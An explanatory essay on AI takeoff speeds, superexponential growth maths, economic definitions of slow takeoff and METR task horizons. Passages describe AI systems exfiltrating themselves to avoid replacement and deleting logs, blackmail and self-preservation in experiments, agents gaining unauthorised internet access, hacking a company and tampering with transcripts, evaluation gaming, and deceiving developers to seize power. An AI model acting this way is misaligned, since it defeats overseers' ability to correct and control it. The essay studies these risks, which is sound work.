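# How accelerating AI progress and automated AI research shorten the warning time before dangerous capabilities

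## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The warning window is the calendar time between the first clear sign of dangerous behaviour in artificial intelligence (AI) and the point at which AI becomes too capable for people to contain. People have to act on the sign within this window. Some AI safety researchers argue that the window will be shorter than past progress suggests, because AI progress speeds up as it approaches the dangerous range, especially once AI systems do the research that improves AI.

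Suppose a company tells a new AI system, during a test, that a successor will replace it, and the system copies its own files to an outside server and deletes the log. Engineers find and erase the copy, and nobody is harmed, but everyone involved can see that a much more capable system would have succeeded. At the pace of recent years, such a system is three years away. That is enough time for the company to trace the fault in its training methods, and perhaps enough for a legislature to pass a law and set up an inspectorate. Now suppose the company hands its research to AI systems, which make the same three years of progress in eight months. The warning is just as clear and comes at the same level of capability, but the company finishes the more capable system, which nobody can contain, while the legislature is still holding hearings.

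In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, asked how long before the point of no return there will be clear evidence of AI risk. He answered that, other things equal, faster progress through the final range of capabilities leaves less time to respond and means fewer people will be paying attention.

### Terms

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, able to write, program, answer questions and do many other tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) focuses on these models and their risks. It calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, which can happen without any obvious mistake. In one experiment it describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin,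 the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent had learned to reach a location rather than collect the coin, and nothing in its training had revealed the difference. A much more capable misaligned system might resist correction or shutdown to keep pursuing the wrong goal.

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with modest influence to AI far more capable than people, and it may be slow or fast. Davidson distinguishes the takeoff of capabilities (how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and surpass human intelligence) from the takeoff of impact (how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to a transformative one). Capabilities can take off well before impact does. In the extreme case he considers, regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned system takes power by force. The warning window closes when capability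 reaches a certain level, but most people notice AI by its effects, so a society that watches only those effects may get its first clear sign late.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, like savings at a fixed interest rate, so its doubling time never changes. In superexponential growth, the percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses a stricter definition, under which the growth must eventually overtake every exponential.) People often call both kinds "accelerating", which is confusing here because, if the distance to dangerous AI is measured in doublings, only superexponential growth covers the later part faster than the earlier part.

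### From Good's machine to the dispute over takeoff

Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments. The statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later authors date it to 1965). He imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He welcomed the prospect, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers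 an intelligence explosion?*, give the term its present meaning, an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less.

Good's reasoning would hold even if each round of the loop took ten years, and the debate over speed came later. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted a takeoff as slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual change, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did not. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took up the gradualist side. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he reasoned that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing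 itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of world-changing AI first, and that version will already change the world a great deal.

In the transcript of their exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky answered with the example of the nuclear pile, a stack of material in which a chain reaction sustains itself past a critical size. An almost-critical pile came before the critical one, but only by an hour. Christiano's principle guarantees a weaker predecessor but doesn't specify how long people will have to study it. Christiano was uncertain of his own view; Alexander reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

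If Yudkowsky is right, there may be hardly any warning time, whereas Christiano's view allows for some because many intermediate systems would be visible first. But Christiano expected continuous acceleration rather than a sudden breakthrough, so the warning time would still shrink as progress sped up. In its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, favoured a gradual transition but expected even one that started slowly to go "pretty quickly in the final stages".

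### The four premises

One can set the argument out as follows.

1. Some distance in capability separates the first clear sign of danger from the point beyond containment.
2. AI progress per month rises along that distance.
3. It rises mainly because AI systems take over AI research.
4. People and institutions respond at a roughly fixed speed in calendar time.

The conclusion is that the last and most dangerous stage of AI progress leaves the least time to respond. Davidson told Transformer in *When AI starts writing itself* that this period, when the most extreme risks emerge, is "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously". The conclusion would follow even without the premise about AI research, but that premise gives a reason to expect progress to speed up and an idea of when.

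A warning window opens at the first clear warning sign, and whether any sign so far is clear enough is debatable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have produced blackmail, attempted self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a system copying itself out of its developer's computers) under specific circumstances, but it calls these behaviours only possible early warnings. Chan and colleagues describe a later case outside the laboratory, in 2026, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and attempted to tamper with their own transcripts. If this incident counts as the first clear sign, the warning window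 is already open.

The first premise would be false if dangerous systems gave no sign until it was too late. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The premise would also be false if no level of capability were beyond containment, and there may be no definite level at which containment fails. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption by AI alone, without any AI gaining control, so power need not change hands at any particular moment. Bengio and colleagues add that the danger depends on what people connect a system to and allow it to do. For example, a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. People can therefore make the window close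 later by withholding access, or sooner by granting it.

Faster AI progress is a forecast, and Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow down (for example, because data or energy run short), continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. The effect on warning time also depends on when any acceleration happens. If progress accelerates before the first warning sign and then continues at a steady, high speed, the window is short, but its last month brings no more progress than its first. If progress accelerates only after AI can no longer be contained, the acceleration comes too late to shorten the window. Chan and colleagues mention that AI systems might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they do so generally, which would give society more time.

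Chan and colleagues expect that companies may well automate AI research before most other work. AI research takes place on computers and has many clear measures of success, automating it gives a company an advantage over its rivals, and AI companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's. This could accelerate AI progress because a company can use improved software in its research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Whether this feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress is a large open question. It won't be if research hits limits that more and better AI researchers can't overcome, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments or training runs that take months regardless.

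Warning time could also shrink if progress accelerated for some other reason, such as a surge in investment in chips. But automated research could also weaken human oversight as progress speeds up, which investment alone would not do. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise they need to find and fix problems.

Some of the response to dangerous capabilities cannot be sped up. Chan and colleagues write that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after another. Ord expects AI-driven research to move faster than technical safety work, deliberation inside AI companies and society's ability to understand what is happening.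 He adds that larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the time needed to respond is "roughly fixed". AI can help defenders too. Chan and colleagues concede that threats and countermeasures in cybersecurity could both move at the speed of AI, and that AI systems could accelerate safety research. They also urge governments to prepare measures in advance and hold them ready. Alarm may make people act faster as well. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* offers a guess, based on examples it describes as very limited, that people would halt a project that posed a sudden danger with a clear threshold, provided the case against it was easy to follow. Where risk grows slowly, researchers seem more likely to take each small step without weighing it carefully.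 If that is right, people would waste part of a long warning period, so losing it would do less harm than its length suggests.

### Short timelines are a separate claim

The four premises do not settle when dangerous AI will arrive. Forecasts of when AI will reach some high level are called timelines. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Davidson means AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can. If a forecaster moves AGI from 2045 to 2030 and changes nothing else, the forecast leaves fifteen fewer years to prepare, but the warning window stays the same length. If the forecaster instead keeps the 2045 date but comes to expect the final steps to happen within months, most of the warning window disappears, while the total time to prepare is unchanged. People who say that "things are moving fast" may mean that AGI will arrive soon or that the final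 steps will be quick, and evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

OpenAI's essay in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* lays out a two-by-two matrix of possibilities, with AGI soon or far off and takeoff slow or fast. According to the essay, many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. It seemed to them that reaching AGI soon would make coordination easier and leave less of a compute overhang, a stock of chips that an advance in software could suddenly exploit.

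Davidson notes that, for a given difficulty of training AGI, a faster takeoff implies a later AGI, because earlier systems did less to speed up the work. On that reasoning, AI that helps researchers steadily for years leads to an earlier AGI and a slower takeoff than AI that helps little until late and then does nearly everything.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* concludes that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it is worth giving up some of the earlier time to get more of the later. Davidson gives a reason to value the later time more highly, which is that safety work probably does the most good on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. A commenter on OpenAI's essay objected that short timelines help coordination only if developers actually try to coordinate, and that the release of ChatGPT had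 intensified the race between them. Developers who hurry also give up the early years for certain, but they get the slower takeoff only if their forecast is right.

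## How shrinking doubling times shorten the last stretch

If growth speeds up, the time needed to get from one level to another depends on where those levels are. The arithmetic is the same for money, populations and computers, but whether AI will follow it is a separate question.

Ord illustrates this with an example he credits to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI programs running on those computers take over the engineering work that keeps this going. After the first doubling, which takes two years, the programs work twice as fast, so they finish the second in one year. The third takes half a year and the fourth a quarter of a year. Infinitely many doublings fit within 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, and the first takes half of that time.

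Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, compare such a series to Zeno's paradox, in which an arrow has to cover half the distance to its target, then half of what remains, and so on forever. In their example, a population of two grows at 2% a year, and its growth rate doubles whenever the population does. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, and all the doublings together take 69.3. Once the population reaches 1,024, after nine doublings, all the remaining doublings take only seven weeks.

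Solomonoff's original essay, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), used different numbers. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that the halving time would fall to two years once the artificial research community was as large as the human one. His equations reached infinity after anything from under 5 to over 21 years, depending on how much people spent on the machines. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. To convey what that would mean, he asked readers to imagine a century of inventions, including cars, large rockets, fusion bombs and computers, arriving in a single year. He wrote that people had usually had time to adjust to a new technology, and had sometimes used it very poorly even so.

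Yudkowsky had a version with the two-year doubling by 1996, when Hanson (1996) quoted it on a mailing list and objected that computer power is not the same as smartness. Yudkowsky (1998) explained that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback. He did not think the scenario plausible as it stood, partly because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever.

### The general series

Let the first doubling take a time D, and let each later doubling take a fraction q of the time of the one before, with q between 0 and 1. The first n doublings then take

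T = D + Dq + Dq² + … + Dqⁿ⁻¹ = D(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q).

Multiplying the sum by q and subtracting the result from the original cancels everything except D − Dqⁿ, and dividing this by 1 − q gives the short form. If q is less than 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero as n increases, and the total approaches D/(1 − q). With D = 2 years, this limit is 4 years for q = ½, as in Solomonoff's example, and 20 years for q = 0.9. If q = 1, every doubling takes equally long and the total grows without limit.

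The table below uses invented numbers. Capability starts at 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. In the last column, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, so the total time stays under 60 months however many doublings there are.

| Doublings | Rise in capability | Time if every doubling takes 12 months | Time if each takes 80% as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 to 8 | 36 months | 29.3 months |
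| 4 to 6 | 8 to 64 | 36 months | 15.0 months |
| 7 to 9 | 64 to 512 | 36 months | 7.7 months |
| 10 to 12 | 512 to 4,096 | 36 months | 3.9 months |

Every row covers an eightfold rise, or three doublings. Suppose the first clear sign of danger comes at 512, and people can no longer contain the system at 4,096. With shrinking doubling times, the warning window is 3.9 months. Someone who assumed each doubling would take a year, like the first one, would expect 36 months. Someone who assumed each would take two months, like the most recent one, would expect six. Using the most recent doubling time removes most of the error, but the estimate is still about 50% too long.

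An earlier warning sign lengthens the window, but the later it comes, the less time it adds. The window would be 11.6 months if the sign came at 64 instead of 512, and nearly 27 months if it came at 8.

The formula also gives the time left at any stage. If the next doubling will take a time d, all the remaining doublings, including that one, will take d/(1 − q). That is five times d for q = 0.8 and twice d for q = ½. Even if people could contain AI right up to the limit, a response that takes 12 months to put in place would have to start while the next doubling was still going to take at least 2.4 months (for q = 0.8) or 6 months (for q = ½). A given doubling time is therefore more concerning when doubling times are shrinking faster.

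Real improvements would arrive less regularly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which the waits between improvements are random but become shorter on average. If each improvement doubles capability, the average time left is still the average length of the current doubling divided by 1 − q. But forecasts do not become more precise relative to the time left as the limit approaches. For q = 0.8, the standard deviation is a third of the average time left, whether that time is five years or five weeks, even for a forecaster who knows every parameter of the model. The invented ratio of 0.8 is close to the value of about 0.76 that, according to the paper, Chan and colleagues assume for fully automated AI research.

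### Continuous growth

Capability can also rise smoothly. Call it A, and let f(A) be the speed at which it grows when it stands at level A. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed of the car. Adding up these small times gives the travel time from a level A₁ to a higher level A₂:

t = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₁ to A₂.

For exponential growth, f(A) = kA, where k is a constant. The integral is then

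t = (1/k) ln(A₂/A₁),

so the travel time depends only on the ratio of the two levels. If growth speed rises with the square of capability, f(A) = kA², the integral is

t = (1/k)(1/A₁ − 1/A₂),

and the levels themselves matter. A doubling from A to 2A takes 1/(2kA), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is Solomonoff's series again. The time from A to infinity is 1/(kA), which is twice the time of the next doubling, as the series also gives for q = ½.

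High levels of A add so little time because the growth rate rises by a larger factor than the increase needed for each doubling. Going from 100 to 200 takes a hundred times the increase of going from 1 to 2. With f(A) = kA, growth is also a hundred times as fast at the higher level, so both doublings take the same time. With f(A) = kA², growth is ten thousand times as fast, so the doubling from 100 to 200 takes a hundredth of the time.

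Suppose both curves start at 1 and first double after two years. The exponential takes 6.6 years to grow tenfold each time. The curve with shrinking doubling times goes from 1 to 10 in 3.6 years, from 10 to 100 in 4.3 months, and from 100 to 1,000 in 13 days.

Squaring is an extreme case, but *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) points out that a finite time limit appears if the percentage growth rate rises with any positive power of the quantity, even a very small power. For f(A) = kA¹⁺ᵉ, with e above zero, each doubling takes 2⁻ᵉ times as long as the one before. The ratio of 0.8 in the table corresponds to an e of only about 0.32.

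The window can shrink even if the quantity never doubles infinitely many times in a finite period. Ord describes a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, its doubling time keeps getting shorter, but the quantity is finite at every date. Infinitely many doublings in a finite period would also require ever shorter rounds of research, whereas the window in the table shrinks to 3.9 months within twelve doublings.

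World population shows both how doubling times can shrink and why extrapolating the trend is risky. According to Johansen and Sornette, the population took more than 1,600 years to double from about 300 million to 600 million. The doubling from one billion to two, reached in 1927, took 123 years, and the doubling from two billion to four took 47. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two millennia of population figures. As Li and colleagues recount, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The prediction failed because the growth rate peaked around 1970, at 2.1% a year. But the acceleration lasted long enough that somebody in 1927 who expected the next doubling to take another 123 years would have been wrong by 76 years.

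### Fast growth and accelerating growth

Rapid progress does not shrink the window between a warning sign and the loss of containment if the doubling time stays constant. Suppose capability has always doubled every three months. It then rises sixteenfold every year, but an eightfold rise always takes nine months. If the warning sign and the loss of containment are a factor of eight apart, the window is nine months at any level of capability. That is short, but anyone who has measured the trend can predict how long it will be.

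Ord considers a uniform speed-up, in which AI research runs ten times as fast at every stage. Each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, but the shape of the curve would stay the same. He regards even this as dangerous, since people would have a tenth of the time at each stage. If growth accelerates, the time earlier stages took is also a poor guide to how long later ones will take.

This comparison assumes that a fixed ratio separates the warning sign from the loss of containment. If the gap were a fixed amount instead, the result would change, because even exponential growth with a constant doubling time adds larger and larger amounts. Growing from 100 to 200 takes a full doubling time, but growing from 1,000 to 1,100 takes only about a seventh of one. A steady trend would then leave less time the higher the dangerous level was. Choosing between the two assumptions would require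 knowing what makes a system uncontainable, which can't be determined from the growth curve alone.

Accelerating growth can also look unremarkable for a long time. Sornette and Cauwels show that a curve heading for a finite limit can rise more gently than an exponential for most of its course and overtake it only near the end. They fitted an exponential to the price of Bitcoin before its fall in late November 2013 and got an average growth rate of almost 700% a year. That rate was much too high for most of the period and too low for the final weeks, because the growth rate had been rising. An average over the whole period hides this rise, which is what shortens the last stretch.

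A graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, shows the difference between a high growth rate and a rising one. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, which is steeper if growth is faster, and superexponential growth curves upwards.

The same progress can be superexponential on one scale but not on the logarithm of that scale. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithms of an underlying measure of playing strength. If a program's rating grew exponentially, doubling every year, its strength would grow superexponentially.

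## Slow takeoff defined by output doublings, and the warning it guarantees

Capability has no agreed unit, so it is hard to tell when it has doubled. In "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano therefore used gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected an eight-year doubling to precede a two-year doubling in the same way, and so on. The longer interval has to end before the shorter one begins, because otherwise any one-year doubling would meet the condition by being part of a four-year interval in which output also doubles.

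A slow takeoff in this sense would still be the fastest growth in history, since the last doubling of world output took about 19 years. It could also bring large changes sooner than a fast takeoff, because weaker AI would transform the economy first. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* warns that policymakers will think "slow" describes when takeoff happens rather than the shape of the growth curve, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

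### Why Christiano expected output to rise early

Christiano thought economic output was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantages. He expected AI that could make the economy grow by 100% a year to arrive after AI that could make it grow by perhaps 50%, probably years later rather than months.

Output will rise early only if a slightly worse version of world-changing AI is easier to build and nearly as useful, and somebody wants to build it. Christiano expected profit to motivate developers. In a passage he discusses with Yudkowsky, he supposes that a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, a developer could have spent half as much to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and would have made enormous profits in those six months.

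Humans and chimpanzees are an obvious counterexample to the idea that a slightly worse version is nearly as useful. Their brains are similar, but chimpanzees have almost no technology. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness in science or engineering, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can. He therefore expected usefulness to rise fairly steadily. He also expected companies to deploy each generation of AI faster than the last, so that systems of intermediate ability would have time to affect the economy.

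Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had changed relatively few genes and produced a creature that could master many new fields at once, so a small design change can have this effect even if nobody intends it. He also doubted that nearly finished technologies usually have nearly the full impact, and asked which company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value. He argued that even useful AI would run into laws and bureaucracy. For example, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic. He expected world output to stay on trend until AI abruptly ended the world.

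Christiano later raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, though he thought most of the fast cases would only just miss his definition of slow. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are similarly divided. In April 2025, the 221 people who had answered *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) put the chance that the four-year doubling comes first at 57%. In October 2025, forecasters answering *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) gave a 43% chance of this happening before 2050.

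### How much notice the definition guarantees

An economy that doubles in four years grows by an average of about 19% a year, which nobody would miss. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, world growth last exceeded 5% in a single year in 2006, and its five-year average last did in 1974. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out that several East Asian economies have grown at double-digit rates, but they were catching up with richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do.

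However, statisticians can confirm a four-year doubling only after the four years are over and they have added up the figures. The definition sets no minimum time between that confirmation and the start of the first one-year doubling.

Suppose output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one. A government that waits for the first doubling to finish has two years before the one-year doubling begins. If doubling times keep halving, as in Solomonoff's series, all later doublings happen within four years of the end of the first.

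Suppose output grows by 3% a year for three years, by 83% in the fourth, and by 100% in the fifth, at a steady pace within each year. The first four years raise output by a factor of 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.83, which is 2, and the one-year doubling begins as soon as they end. This path counts as slow under the four-before-one condition, even though the economy looks normal for the first three years. It fails the eight-before-two condition, because output doubles in the two years starting early in the third year, and before then it had only ever grown by 3% a year. Most people leave out this second condition when they quote the definition, but it makes a large difference to the warning.

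If growth starts at 3% a year and never slows, we can calculate the minimum warning time that each condition allows.

| Conditions that hold | Least time with growth above 3% before the first one-year doubling begins |
|---|---|
| 4 years before 1 | 10 months |
| 4 before 1, and 8 before 2 | 29 months |
| 4 before 1, 8 before 2, and 16 before 4 | 54 months |

The first figure holds because growth must stay below 100% a year until the first one-year doubling begins. Four years at 3% raise output by only 13%, and even growth of just under 100% a year needs more than ten months to turn that into a doubling. By the same reasoning, at least 17 months of faster growth come before the first two-year doubling. That doubling must begin at least a year before the first one-year doubling, since output also doubles over any two years that end with a one-year doubling. The 17 months and the additional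 year add up to 29 months. The last row extends Christiano's "and so on" by one step.

These figures all concern economic growth, but AI could become dangerous before growth speeds up. Suppose AI companies use their best systems mainly for their own research and sell little to anyone else. Research speeds up, output keeps growing at 3%, and in the third year people can no longer contain the systems. If the systems then take a few years to spread through the economy, output may well double in four years before it doubles in one. The takeoff would count as slow, even though the time for a warning had passed before growth changed.

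### Historical precedents

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examines whether the world economy has ever failed Christiano's test on a longer timescale. It uses estimates of gross world product from Wikipedia, most of which came from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, AI Impacts calculated how long output had taken to double, then checked whether any doubling completed before that one began had taken at most four times as long.

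Two periods failed the test. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. It also appears to have doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. Records for the second case are sparse, so AI Impacts made a rough estimate. Late in the preceding period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and it needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double. At that pace a doubling would have taken 45,000 years, or longer if growth had been slower earlier. The faster growth coincides with the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC.

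A third period came close to failing. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. The period passes because output had doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, and AI Impacts considered this perhaps a different kind of case.

The Industrial Revolution also passes this test. Using David Roodman's data set, Davidson calculated that the four doublings up to 1913 took 539, 223, 83 and 33 years, each between two and three times as fast as the one before. He measures takeoff speed by this ratio, and calls four or more fast and two or less slow. His best guess for AI was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2, but he gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8.

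The precedents show that a jump of this size is possible but rare. They are weak evidence about AI because both exceptions probably belong to a single event, the rise of farming, and nobody measured output at the time. Even in the "fast" cases, people had centuries to adapt.

### Losing control before output rises

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, may come before economic growth speeds up. AI would cause both, but they might require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to happen once AI has those abilities. Anyone who expects them to arrive together therefore has to explain why.

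Raising world output means designing products, building factories and replacing large numbers of workers with AI that is cheaper than they are. Gaining political influence might take much less. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run becomes the power behind a political faction. A misaligned system might only have to persuade its developers that their safety method had worked, when many respected people already believed it had. AI that is good at persuasion could also damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on a response.

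Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on its old trend, and its growth did not accelerate much until about 1850. In his view, much of the world had passed the point of no return before there was any sign of it in the growth data. A participant in the discussion of the essay gave a modern version in which American output doubles in 15 years and then in 7, and an observer first suspects a new era of growth at the end of the second doubling.

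Christiano was not persuaded because, by Kokotajlo's account, he expected AI products to have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Companies could then deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. He conceded that his arguments were inconclusive and that the point of no return might also come years after growth accelerates. The colonial example is less alarming in one respect, since people facing an invasion did not need output figures to know they were in danger. But it does show that control over much of the world can change hands while world output looks normal.

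### Steady progress in AI, sudden growth in output

Output could also jump even if AI improved at a constant rate. AI starts as a tiny part of the economy, so very rapid growth in AI output hardly changes the total until AI produces about as much as everything else. Christiano worked through a simple case in which AI and people do interchangeable work and AI output triples every year. In the table below, human output stays fixed at 1.

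| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. Total output then doubles in the fifth year alone. Tripling each year is therefore roughly the rate of AI output growth that separates slow takeoff from fast by Christiano's definition. Even at that rate, growth in total output reaches 20% only in the third year, which ends a year before the one-year doubling begins.

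When he made this calculation, Christiano thought that AI output was growing more than threefold a year. He still considered a slow takeoff about as likely as a fast one, partly because AI and people are not really interchangeable. If AI does the short tasks and people do the long ones, they produce more together than they would separately, so output rises earlier. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this effect alone would make the takeoff clearly slow. Critics who think people and AI add little to each other's work expect output to stay flat for longer. It is also uncertain how much AI will earn before it can transform the economy. Christiano thought that revenue in the tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely, but that with tens or hundreds of billions, much would depend on how far investors bid up the value of AI in advance.

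### Why output may lag behind capability

Davidson distinguishes a takeoff of capabilities from a takeoff of impact, which explains why a measure of output can mislead in both directions. He calls economic measures lagging indicators of what AI can do, because they may not show a change until long after someone has developed dangerous capabilities. If people keep AI under control, he expects capabilities to take off within about three years but deployment across the economy to take about ten, since firms adopt technology slowly, workers resist, and people hesitate to hand over decisions. If AI is misaligned, he expects impact to take off faster than capabilities. His extreme example is a sudden seizure of power.

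Physical limits could also hold output back. In the growth model Davidson uses to estimate the length of takeoff, unlimited intellectual work raises output only about fourfold if buildings, machines and technology stay the same, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) observes that computing keeps doubling in productivity while growth remains lower than in the 1960s, and that another doubling of farm productivity would make little difference. The way statisticians measure output adds to the problem. If AI makes half of all goods nearly free and the other half only slightly cheaper, people spend almost all their money on the second half, and measured output hardly depends on whether the first half became ten times cheaper or ten thousand times.

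However, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. If companies automate that much before AI becomes uncontainable, output will give some warning. Davidson thought AI would probably have a visible economic effect first, and put the chance that it could disempower humanity before adding $3 trillion a year to the economy at about 15%. That sum corresponds to automating about 6% of intellectual work, and he expected AI to be capable of more than 60% of that work before it posed such a threat. Developers would also be training AI to do profitable work and trying to prevent it from seizing power. But $3 trillion is only a few per cent of world output, so even if Davidson is right, the economic effect that came first could be far smaller than a doubling of output in four years.

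### What the definition tells a forecaster

Fast growth would be strong evidence that an economic takeoff had begun. Davidson suggests measuring how long annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%, excluding any recovery from war or disaster. He chose 5% because it is well above the recent rate of about 3%, and 20% because he expects people to struggle to keep up with an economy growing that fast. This measure gives an earlier signal than a completed four-year doubling, though the 5% and 20% thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

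Normal growth is much less informative, since it is compatible with both a slow takeoff decades away and a sudden one next year. But it does limit what a forecaster can consistently believe. Someone who sees 3% growth today and expects a one-year doubling of output to begin within the next four years cannot also expect a slow takeoff in the full sense, in which output doubles in 16 years before it doubles in 4, in 8 before 2, and in 4 before 1. That would take at least 54 months of faster growth, provided growth does not slow down on the way. A forecaster who does expect a slow takeoff can work backwards from the predicted date to the latest month in which growth would have to start rising. If growth is still 3% after that month, either the date was too early or the takeoff will not be slow.

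## Whether the length of tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially

World output may respond late to AI, so forecasters also measure AI systems directly. They most often cite the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the time horizon is a good guide to how close AI is to dangerous capabilities, the last stretch before them will pass faster than earlier ones only if the horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking.

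### How METR measures the horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks AI can do. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the average (geometric mean) of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. An AI system attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

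Longer tasks are usually harder for AI, and METR fits a curve to the decline in success. For a task of length t, the probability of success is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where METR picks the h and β that best fit each model's results. When t equals h, p is ½, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, METR (2026) calculated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in March. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

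A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster. It doesn't mean that the model can do any 12 hours of an employee's work, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and the people METR times know as little about the task beforehand as a new hire would. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

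### The measured doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend, keeping the old estimates for models from before 2023.

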